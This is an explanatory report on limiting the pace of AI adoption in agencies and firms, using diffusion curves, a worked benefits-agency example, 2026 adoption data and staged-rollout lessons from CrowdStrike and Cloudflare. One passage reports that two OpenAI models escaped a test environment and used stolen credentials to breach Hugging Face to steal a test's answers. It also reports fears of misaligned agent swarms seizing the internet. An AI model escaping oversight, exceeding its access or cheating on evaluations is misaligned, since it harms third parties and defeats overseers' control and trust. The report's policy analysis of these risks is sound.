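# Limiting the pace of AI adoption in companies and government agencies as a safety measure

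## What it means to limit the pace of adoption rather than research

A government, a company or an AI supplier can limit how fast people adopt artificial intelligence without restricting the research behind it. An agency might let one office try an AI system before the others get it. A supplier might offer a new system to a few hundred customers first, and a regulator might ask for evidence from small-scale use before it permits large-scale use. Each of these is a pace limit, a rule that caps how fast use may grow. The safety case for pace limits is that slower growth gives people time to find errors and maintain oversight.

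A limit on the pace of adoption concerns how many people rely on AI models, what they rely on them for, and how much is at stake. It is easily confused with a more prominent idea, slowing the development of AI itself. During 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees called for ways to do that because they were worried about how capable the models become.

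### From a new method to everyday use

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, and innovation is the development of products and applications from those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption rises, and for a disruptive technology it can require changes to organisations, norms and laws. This report also uses "deployment" to mean putting a particular AI system to work on real tasks, because an organisation can adopt a system in one decision and deploy it over several years.

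Suppose an agency decides claims for disability benefit. An AI developer trains a model that reads medical letters well (invention). A software contractor builds it into a product that summarises a claim and drafts a decision (innovation). The agency buys the product and starts using it on claims (adoption and deployment), and over the next few years other agencies do the same (diffusion). Any of these stages could be slowed. The developer could postpone training the model, which would delay every later use of it, including uses that worry nobody. A law could require the contractor to test the product on old claims with known outcomes before selling it. The agency could start with one office. A finance ministry could let only five more agencies a year adopt the product, or the contractor could take no new customers until existing ones had reported their errors.

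The reason to limit adoption rather than research is that some faults appear only in use. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, and one of their examples is Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. That information was not yet available when physicians needed the prediction. More months of research on the same records might well have left the mistake in place, whereas a trial in a couple of hospitals that tracked missed cases would probably have exposed it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that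 safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work. If they are right, a deliberate limit would have less effect there.

### What a pace limit can hold back

Use can grow in four ways, and a limit can apply to any of them. In the benefits agency they might look like this:

| What the limit holds back | A cautious start | A later stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of users | Twelve caseworkers in one office | Every caseworker in forty offices |
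| Range of tasks | Summarising medical letters | Summarising letters, checking income, drafting decisions |
| Authority to act without approval | A caseworker signs off every decision | The system pays or refuses, and caseworkers see a sample |
| Stakes | Small one-off grants | Stopping a long-term disability payment |

An agency can hold the number of users steady while the system's tasks, authority or stakes grow. For example, it could keep the system with the same twelve caseworkers for a year but move it from summarising letters to refusing claims, and anyone who counted only users would see no growth. Users and tasks together largely determine the exposure, which is the number of decisions, people or machines that the system affects over a period. Authority determines how many people can catch a fault before it takes effect. This matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks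 of many steps and act through software tools, because an agent can take ten more steps before anyone has checked the first. Stakes determine how much harm each error does and whether anyone can repair it. The agency can reissue a late clothing grant, but paying arrears does not restore a flat that a claimant lost when the payments stopped.

A pace limit, unlike a ban or a fixed cap, can eventually allow full adoption. In an agency that processes claims, a ban would keep the AI system from handling any of them, and a fixed cap might hold it to a tenth permanently. A pace limit might allow a tenth this quarter and a fifth the next, provided that a hand check of a sample finds no more mistakes than caseworkers make, and in time the system may handle every claim. This is called a staged rollout, and the test between two stages is a stage gate. These categories overlap. A gate that no system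 can pass amounts to a cap, and a gate that opens on a set date regardless of the error rate does little except delay adoption. A moratorium with an end date is a ban while it lasts and a crude pace limit over a longer period.

### The safety claim and what it needs

The claim to test is that slower adoption gives people time to find errors, build oversight and withdraw a system before it does serious harm. This depends on the detection lag and the safety margin. The detection lag is the time from a fault's first effect to its discovery by someone who can act on it. The safety margin is the time, or the unused capacity, left between the appearance of a fault and serious harm from it. Suppose the benefits system misreads one kind of specialist's letter, and three months pass before the first successful appeals reveal the mistake. If one office uses the system and receives 30 such letters in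 that time, the agency has 30 claims to reopen. If all forty offices use it and each receives 30, the agency has 1,200 claims to reopen, because more claims were exposed to the same fault over the same three months.

Slowing adoption works as a safety measure only if errors become visible while use is still small. When an AI system decides benefit claims, people it wrongly refuses will often appeal, but people it overpays seldom report it, so overpayments may go unnoticed until the annual audit, when the rollout may already be complete. Other faults may not appear at small scale at all. For example, fraudsters have little reason to look for a system's weak spots while only one office uses it. People can learn about a technology's harms by deploying it more widely, which economists call "learning by doing", or simply as time passes without wider use ("learning by waiting"). Where most of the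 learning comes from use, a slower rollout also delays the discovery of harms.

Someone also has to recheck decisions while adoption is slow. Otherwise, the agency reaches full scale later and knows no more than it did at the start.

Once an agency finds a fault in a deployed system, it has to be able to roll back, which means withdrawing the system or returning to the earlier way of working. Rollback gets harder with every experienced caseworker who leaves. An agency that has let those people go may find the fault early enough and still be unable to pay claimants without the system.

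For a limit on adoption to work, the restricted use must also not move elsewhere. Caseworkers who are denied a tool may paste claimants' letters into a public chatbot without telling anyone, which is known as unapproved use or shadow AI. Leakage is the share of restricted use that moves to people, firms or countries outside the limit. When leakage is high, official figures show a slow rollout while the real exposure grows where nobody is monitoring it.

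Even where all of this holds, delay can harm claimants. If the system decides claims better or faster than the caseworkers do, each month of slow rollout leaves some claimants with a worse or later decision than they could have had.

### The 2026 campaign to pace AI development

In the AI industry, "pacing" usually refers to the development of AI rather than its adoption. On 28 July 2026, employees of the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signers Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. A few days later Willison (2026) gave the count as 1,324. The signers wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools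 to pace progress deliberately across the frontier, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. One sentence, which Reece quoted on a personal blog, comes close to the argument for limiting adoption. It says that industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" to address risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But the signers want to be able to pace "the frontier of automated AI development", where AI systems may come to design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

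The letter followed an incident that a limit on adoption would not have prevented. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models, one newly released and one an unreleased research system, had broken out of an internal test environment. They reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. No customer had the research system. The incident is a hard case for Narayanan and Kapoor unless "deployment" is stretched to cover a developer's own tests, and it helps explain why people who worry about such models focus on training rather than adoption. In a podcast interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies may have to pace AI development to leave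 "enough time for society to harden" around new levels of capability. Adopters would do much of that hardening, but developers would still control the pace. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

By September, Amodei was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He said this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take adequate time to safeguard their models and align them (make them behave as intended), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The other was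 his fear that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. None of these steps limits how many firms or agencies use existing models.

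Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who objected that adversaries would catch up, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had already conceded part of the point, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead China's. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) challenged Amodei's comparison of his embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf argued that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Without such force, he argued, the evaluators would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy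 company Enron. The objection applies almost unchanged to adoption, because a supplier that sets the pace of its own sales, or an agency that decides whether it has passed its own stage gates, has a strong incentive to let itself proceed.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Pacing the frontier would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security had not improved to match, as quoted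 in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic also took three steps of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competition with other companies. Anthropic also moved pretraining, the first long phase of training, for its next model from November to January. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests, improve. Of these steps, only the release pause affects ordinary adopters, and it covers only the newest models. A firm that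 already uses an older Claude model to handle customer complaints can still extend it to every department. The 14-day wait also limits use, but only Anthropic's own use for research on successors.

Several critics found this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had likened the September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and after the November essay revised the slower speed to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to go further, but called the safety standard that Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an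 international deal. He estimates that, on generous assumptions, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low. Still, a long delay at one step can do little to delay the harm. The same applies to adoption, since holding one office back for six months does not put off the harm by six months if the other thirty-nine carry on.

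Amodei recalled in September that people had proposed pauses since 2023, but that the idea made little sense to him then because he wondered, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do both, which makes them worth studying, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants to use the time for public deliberation.

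An organization that adopts AI more slowly also has to decide how to use the extra time. A benefits agency cannot do much for alignment research, but it can decide a sample of claims a second time by hand, trace which appeals succeed and why, train caseworkers to challenge the system's drafts, and rehearse a week with the system switched off. It can do most of this only with the system it is running, on its own claims. The agency would need to do this work even if every AI company stopped training new models, because it could still use the models already on sale, well or badly, on every claim it receives.

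## How fast AI spreads when no rule slows it

A pace limit has no effect if adoption would have stayed below it anyway. Suppose a finance ministry lets five more agencies a year adopt AI benefits software, but only three a year would have bought it. Any safety margin then comes from slow procurement, staff training and wary managers rather than from the cap. To judge what a limit would add, we need to know how fast AI use would grow without it.

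Economists usually describe that growth with an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly at first because few people have seen the technology work. It speeds up as adopters show it to others, then levels off as few people remain to persuade. The simplest equation for such a curve is

da/dt = k·a·(1−a)

where a is the share of possible users who have adopted, t is time in years, and k is a constant that sets the speed. The factor a represents the people from whom others can learn, and (1−a) the people who have yet to adopt. While a is small, use doubles about every 0.69/k years, or every 17 months if k is 0.5. Growth peaks when half have adopted, at k/4 a year, which for the same k is 12.5 percentage points.

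A common way to compare technologies is the time they take to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. On a logistic curve, where a is the share that has adopted, the logarithm of the odds, ln(a/(1−a)), rises by a constant k every year. Going from 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) to 90 percent (odds of 9 to 1) raises it by 2·ln 9, or about 4.4, which takes 4.4/k years. That is 22 years if k is 0.2, nearly nine years if k is 0.5, and one year if k is 4.4.

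The equation assumes that everyone adopts eventually. If only a share c ever adopts, (1−a/c) replaces (1−a), and the same early figures imply a higher k and an earlier plateau. Nobody knows c early in a technology's spread, so forecasts from such curves deserve little trust.

### What earlier technologies took

The economist Zvi Griliches, in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), fitted curves of this kind to the share of each US state's corn land planted with hybrid seed. He gave each state its own starting date, speed and ceiling. In Iowa k was about 1, so farmers went from 10 to 90 percent in a little over four years. Farmers in parts of the South started about a decade later and moved more slowly. Griliches traced the starting dates largely to seed companies, which had to breed a hybrid for each region and went first where they expected the best market. He traced the speed largely to how much a farmer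 gained by switching. Hybrid seed was also easy to try, since a farmer could plant a few acres in spring and compare the yields in autumn.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 to estimate how long after a technology's invention a country first adopts it. They estimated an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. Such a lag delays the start of a technology's spread within a country without slowing the spread itself.

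Electric motors spread slowly even within one rich country. Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), reported that they supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Their share reached about half only around 1920. Those two points imply a k of roughly 0.15, or about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use David's history to explain why AI may also spread slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned the whole layout around production lines. They also had to find, by experiment, new ways to organise, hire and train workers.

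AI resembles both cases, depending on the use. A caseworker can try a chatbot on one letter and judge the result within a minute, which is even easier than testing hybrid corn on a few acres. An agency that wants AI to decide claims from start to finish has to reorganize its files, appeals and staffing, much as the factory owners had to rebuild their floors.

### Whether safety concerns already slow AI

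Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a second reason to expect slow adoption in high-stakes work. They compiled about 50 uses of "predictive optimization", which is machine learning that helps make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a few hand-picked inputs. Organisations rarely use more complex methods, and the pair found no use of transformers, the design behind today's language models.

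Their explanation is that nobody can test a complex model for every condition it will meet, so organisations hold back and regulators require them to. Their examples of such regulation are the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, they argue, because developers could safely make each round of road testing only slightly larger than the last. They predict that diffusion will remain slow wherever errors have serious consequences. They also say that the reasons for the lag need more empirical study, with good cause, since thin budgets and old computer systems could also keep a court or a welfare office on simple regression.

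Their main example is Epic's sepsis tool, and the outside test of it supports only half of the argument. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the tool's risk scores with the patients who developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 stays. At the score they used as the threshold for an alert, the tool missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67 percent. It flagged 18 percent of all stays, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. On a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not given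 antibiotics in time.

These numbers support the point about testing, but hundreds of US hospitals were already using the tool when Wong and colleagues published. Safety concerns had not kept it out of a setting where a missed case can kill, perhaps because hospitals that ran Epic's records software could use it without bringing in a separate system.

Critics of the "normal technology" view argue that AI is entering high-stakes work in a similar way. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that professionals such as doctors were already consulting general chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve a specialised system. Business surveys offer some support. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of US Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that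 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, compared with 24.6 percent of all employer businesses. If safety concerns held back every kind of use, the health care figure should be lower than the overall one. However, the survey covers any business function, so a clinic that uses AI only to write advertisements counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that safety concerns slow the adoption of systems that make decisions, even if those concerns don't stop people from asking a chatbot before making their own.

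The two sides also read the same surveys differently. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of US adults, and Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and that having tried a tool differs from relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may well have spread more slowly than the computer when measured by hours of use.

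### Adoption in late 2026

The longest official series on firms comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 US businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", which, as the policy research group EIG points out, left out uses such as marketing and accounting. When the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", the share of users rose from about 10 to 17.3 percent. In October 2026, following a presidential order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The share of businesses unsure whether they used AI then rose to 13.9 percent, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether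 They Use AI* (2026), but nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise.

Ramp, a company that handles business spending, measures AI adoption by counting payments. Its report *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) put the share of businesses with AI spending at 46.6 percent in January. By September the share was 55.9 percent, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Benaich warns that Ramp's data cover only its own customers, omit free tools, and don't show whether anyone uses what the firm bought. Firms that use AI are also larger on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers.

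| What the figure counts | Share | Period | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US employer businesses that used AI for any function in the past two weeks | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 | Kent Applied |
| The same, businesses with 250 or more employees (average of six surveys) | 40.7% | To 4 October 2026 | Willison |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | September 2026 | Benaich |
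| US workers aged 18–64 who use generative AI for work | 40.5% | August 2026 | Harvard University |
| US work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 | Harvard University |

Adoption levels differ widely, but the business series imply much the same speed. On the older Census question, adoption rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, which implies a k of about 0.5 on the S-curve. On the broader question, it rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, which also implies a k of about 0.5. Ramp's two figures give slightly more than 0.5. At that speed, firms would take almost nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, twice as long as Iowa's corn farmers took, and would reach 90 percent around 2033. These estimates assume that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI. If only half ever do, the recent Census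 figures imply a k of about 0.7, and adoption is already growing at close to its fastest rate.

Growth has been slower among workers. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports, from surveys by Bick and colleagues, that the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, a k of less than 0.3. Over the same period, the share of work hours that involved AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. The tracker's August figure of 5.3 percent is lower, but a single quarter's dip may be noise. The share of workers who use AI for work at all has hardly changed lately. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives about 41 percent for November 2025 from the same survey.

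Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55 percent of workers do not use AI regularly. The 9 percent of workers who say AI saves them eight or more hours a week account for more than half of all the hours saved. If other users came to depend on AI as much as that 9 percent, exposure to AI would multiply even if no one else started using it.

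Figures on AI agents are weaker. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a worldwide survey of organisations by the consultancy McKinsey. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These are shares of survey respondents, and they do not measure how many agents an organisation runs or what those agents may do without approval.

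The best available count of AI adoption in US federal agencies is the number of "use cases", the entries in each agency's inventory of its AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 571 use cases in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Those involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. One entry may be a pilot with ten users or a system that screens millions of applications, so exposure to AI could have grown far more or far less than the number of entries. Spending has continued to rise since then. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) describes significant growth in federal AI contracts, though contracts, like inventory entries, are poor measures of how many decisions a system affects.

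### Where ordinary friction leaves little time

Across the whole economy, friction still gives people a good deal of time to notice faults. With a quarter of firms using AI and k at 0.5, the share grows by about nine percentage points a year, or less than one point a month. Whether that is slow enough depends on how long people take to notice a fault. They probably have the most time when an organisation has to redesign work before AI is useful, because the redesign takes years and many people look at the process along the way.

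These curves describe the first decision to use AI, but much of the risk comes later. When a supplier replaces the model behind a product, customers who adopted the product years ago may all get the new model in the same week. If an update goes from 10 to 90 percent of customers in a month, its growth rate k is about 53 a year, roughly a hundred times the rate at which US firms have been taking up AI. A fault in the new model spreads as fast as the update, because the friction that slowed the original adoption over years doesn't slow updates.

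An organization can also expand what its installed tools do with few further checks. A hospital that has bought a records system has already completed the procurement, the security review and most of the training, so adding a predictive feature may need little more than a manager's consent. An agent that drafts refunds may need only a changed permission to pay them. Managers under pressure to meet an official adoption target have a reason to rush these approvals.

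General chatbots may spread to new tasks without anyone making a decision that could be delayed. A caseworker who uses one to tidy up letters can start asking it whether to refuse a claim without buying or installing anything, and none of the surveys above would show the change.

A rule that slows the purchase of large new AI systems would therefore often duplicate an existing delay. It would slow adoption more if it applied to updates, new permissions and new tasks for tools that people already have.

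## How slower adoption limits the harm of an undiscovered error

An error in an AI system goes on doing harm until someone notices it. Suppose that a share f of the system's decisions is wrong because of the error, and that the system makes u(t) decisions a month at time t. The number of wrong decisions before discovery is then

H = f × ∫₀ᴸ u(t) dt

where L is the detection lag. In words, the harm is the fault rate times the exposure summed over the lag. A pace limit doesn't change f. It holds down u while people look for the error.

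If use grows at a steady rate g from a starting level u₀, it multiplies by e^(gL) during the lag L before anyone knows about the error, and the total comes to f·u₀·(e^(gL) − 1)/g. Judging whether a rollout is too fast therefore requires both the growth rate and the lag. At the recent pace of adoption by US firms, use multiplies by at most 1.28 over a six-month lag. Early in an update that reaches most of a supplier's customers within a month, use multiplies by more than seven in two weeks.

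### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a large benefits agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a month. A single fault causes its AI system to decide 0.2 percent of claims wrongly, and appeals reveal the fault after six months.

| Rollout | AI decisions in six months | Wrong decisions before discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full use from the first day | 6,000,000 | 12,000 |
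| 1 percent of claims at first, doubling every two months | 140,000 | 280 |
| A steady 1 percent of claims | 60,000 | 120 |

In the middle row, use grows in steps, from 1 percent for two months to 2 percent and then 4 percent. If use grew smoothly at the same rate, there would be about 404 wrong decisions, because use would start rising on the first day.

The doubling rollout looks nearly as safe as the steady one, but its harm grows much faster as the lag lengthens. If appeals took twelve months, harm would double to 24,000 at full use and to 240 at a steady 1 percent, but would rise ninefold, to 2,520, in the doubling rollout.

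As a rule of thumb, the doubling time has to be at least as long as the detection lag, so that use no more than doubles before anyone finds a fault. With a six-month lag, going from 1 percent of claims to all of them would take about 40 months. If the agency rechecked enough decisions to cut the lag to one month, it could reach full use in about seven months.

Treating L as fixed overstates the benefit of a slow rollout, though. People usually need to see several similar mistakes before they recognise a pattern, and a small rollout takes longer to produce them. Suppose every wrong decision leads to a successful appeal six months later, and staff recognise the pattern after 100 successful appeals. The system makes its first 100 wrong decisions in a day and a half at full use and in five months at 1 percent. Staff therefore discover the error after about 12,100 wrong decisions at full use and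 220 at 1 percent. The slow rollout keeps most of its advantage because appeals account for most of the lag. If appeals took no time, both rollouts would make 100 wrong decisions before staff discovered the error, so the slow one would only delay the harm.

### How many clean cases count as evidence

A run of correct decisions lets the agency put an upper limit on the fault rate before it expands. If the chance of a fault in each case is p, the chance of n fault-free cases in a row is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. The agency therefore needs about 3/p fault-free cases to be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below p, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 fault-free cases, which takes three months at the 1 percent stage. If one fault turns up along the way, the number of cases needed rises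 to about 47,000.

A case counts as clean only if someone has confirmed that the decision was right. An agency that relies on appeals to find errors has to wait another six months after the last of those 30,000 decisions, and even then it will have learned little about overpayments.

By the same arithmetic, the agency in the example could have caught the fault by checking relatively few decisions. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, a random sample of 1,500 decisions has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong one. The system makes that many decisions in four or five days at the 1 percent stage. Staff would still have to trace the mistake to its cause, but they could start in the second week instead of the seventh month.

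### Confidence while use is growing

A manager deciding on the next stage of adoption wants to know how likely that stage is to pass without a serious mishap. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out a way to estimate this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, using fleets of self-driving vehicles as their example.

Bishop and colleagues suppose that engineers are, say, 90 percent confident before operation begins that the system has no dangerous fault, and they assume the worst about the other 10 percent. A frequent fault would have caused a mishap by now, and an extremely rare one would probably stay hidden during the next stage too. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have gone unnoticed so far but common enough to cause a mishap soon. Even then, a mishap-free record supports about 94 percent confidence that five times as much further operation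 will also be free of mishaps. For a given starting confidence, this figure depends only on the ratio of future to past operation. Bishop and colleagues call the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence the "confidence horizon".

If a fleet stays the same size, five times the operation takes five times as long, so two clean months support another ten. A growing fleet reaches that amount of operation sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and a clean record of length t supports a further period h for which (t+h)² = 6t². That makes h about 1.45t, so a clean year supports roughly another year and a half.

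A sudden increase in growth shortens the horizon further. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years, which would support ten more years at that size. When production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to 10 months. If production instead runs at three a month for the first year before rising to ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, which gives decision-makers more time to react.

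Growth by a constant percentage is worse still. The same reasoning then gives a horizon of ln 6/g, where g is the continuous growth rate, and a longer clean record does not extend it. For the benefits agency, with use doubling every two months, the horizon is 5.2 months. But appeals take six months, so the agency's latest reliable record is six months old. On these numbers, that is too old to support further expansion.

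Because a single mishap destroys all the confidence, the method suits only severe failures that should never happen early on, not the ordinary errors of a benefits system, which the agency can count. Bishop and colleagues concede that substantial confidence in having no fault at all is implausible for complex machine learning. They propose confidence in a very low fault rate instead, but this works only for a short initial period unless other evidence keeps improving.

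The same three researchers give perhaps the best reason to start small in a two-page paper, *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024). Suppose engineers are 99 percent sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and that if they are wrong it fails at most once in a thousand. The upper bound on the risk of the next use is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that comes from the 1 percent doubt, so proving an even lower failure rate with the same confidence would hardly help. Safe operation does reduce the doubt, slowly. With 80 percent confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, it takes 1,000 accident-free uses before one can believe even 1 in 10,000.

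How staff record failures also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that show when a vehicle's safety software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A benefits agency that logs "errors" without separating wrongful refusals from overpayments has a similar problem.

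### CrowdStrike's release without stages

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, reached millions of computers in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it. Falcon runs deep inside Windows so that it can watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike sent it a configuration file meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27.

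Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 percent of the total. That is more than 100,000 for each minute the faulty file was being distributed. The harm was disproportionate to the percentage of devices affected because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. TechTarget reported that airlines halted flights and that healthcare organisations and government agencies were disrupted. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, and it took ten days to bring about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon back online.

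The fault was almost five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a February version of Falcon, in which one part of the software expected 21 inputs and another supplied 20. Tests and four earlier configuration releases had all passed because none of them made the software read the 21st input, but one of the July releases did. CrowdStrike had trusted the new file partly because of the earlier successes, although they provided no evidence about the input that failed.

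CrowdStrike already staged its software releases. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The company applied none of these safeguards to configuration files. Had it sent the July file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited the same 78 minutes before withdrawing it, about 85,000 would have crashed. It would probably have needed far less time, since crashes are easy to notice.

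Afterwards CrowdStrike added the missing checks and began testing every input field. It now sends new configuration files to a small trial group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. The company also hired two outside firms to review its code.

Companies skip rollout stages because security updates have to reach customers before attackers exploit the flaws they fix. *Code Orange* (2025) describes this trade-off at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, an automatic update to its machine-learning classifier for bots spread worldwide within seconds, and the network failed for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change made to protect customers from a newly found vulnerability took down 28 percent of the applications behind the network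 for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs near-instant release. By May 2026 it had moved its risky configuration changes to gradual rollout with automatic reversal, and it expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

### What a clean pilot can miss

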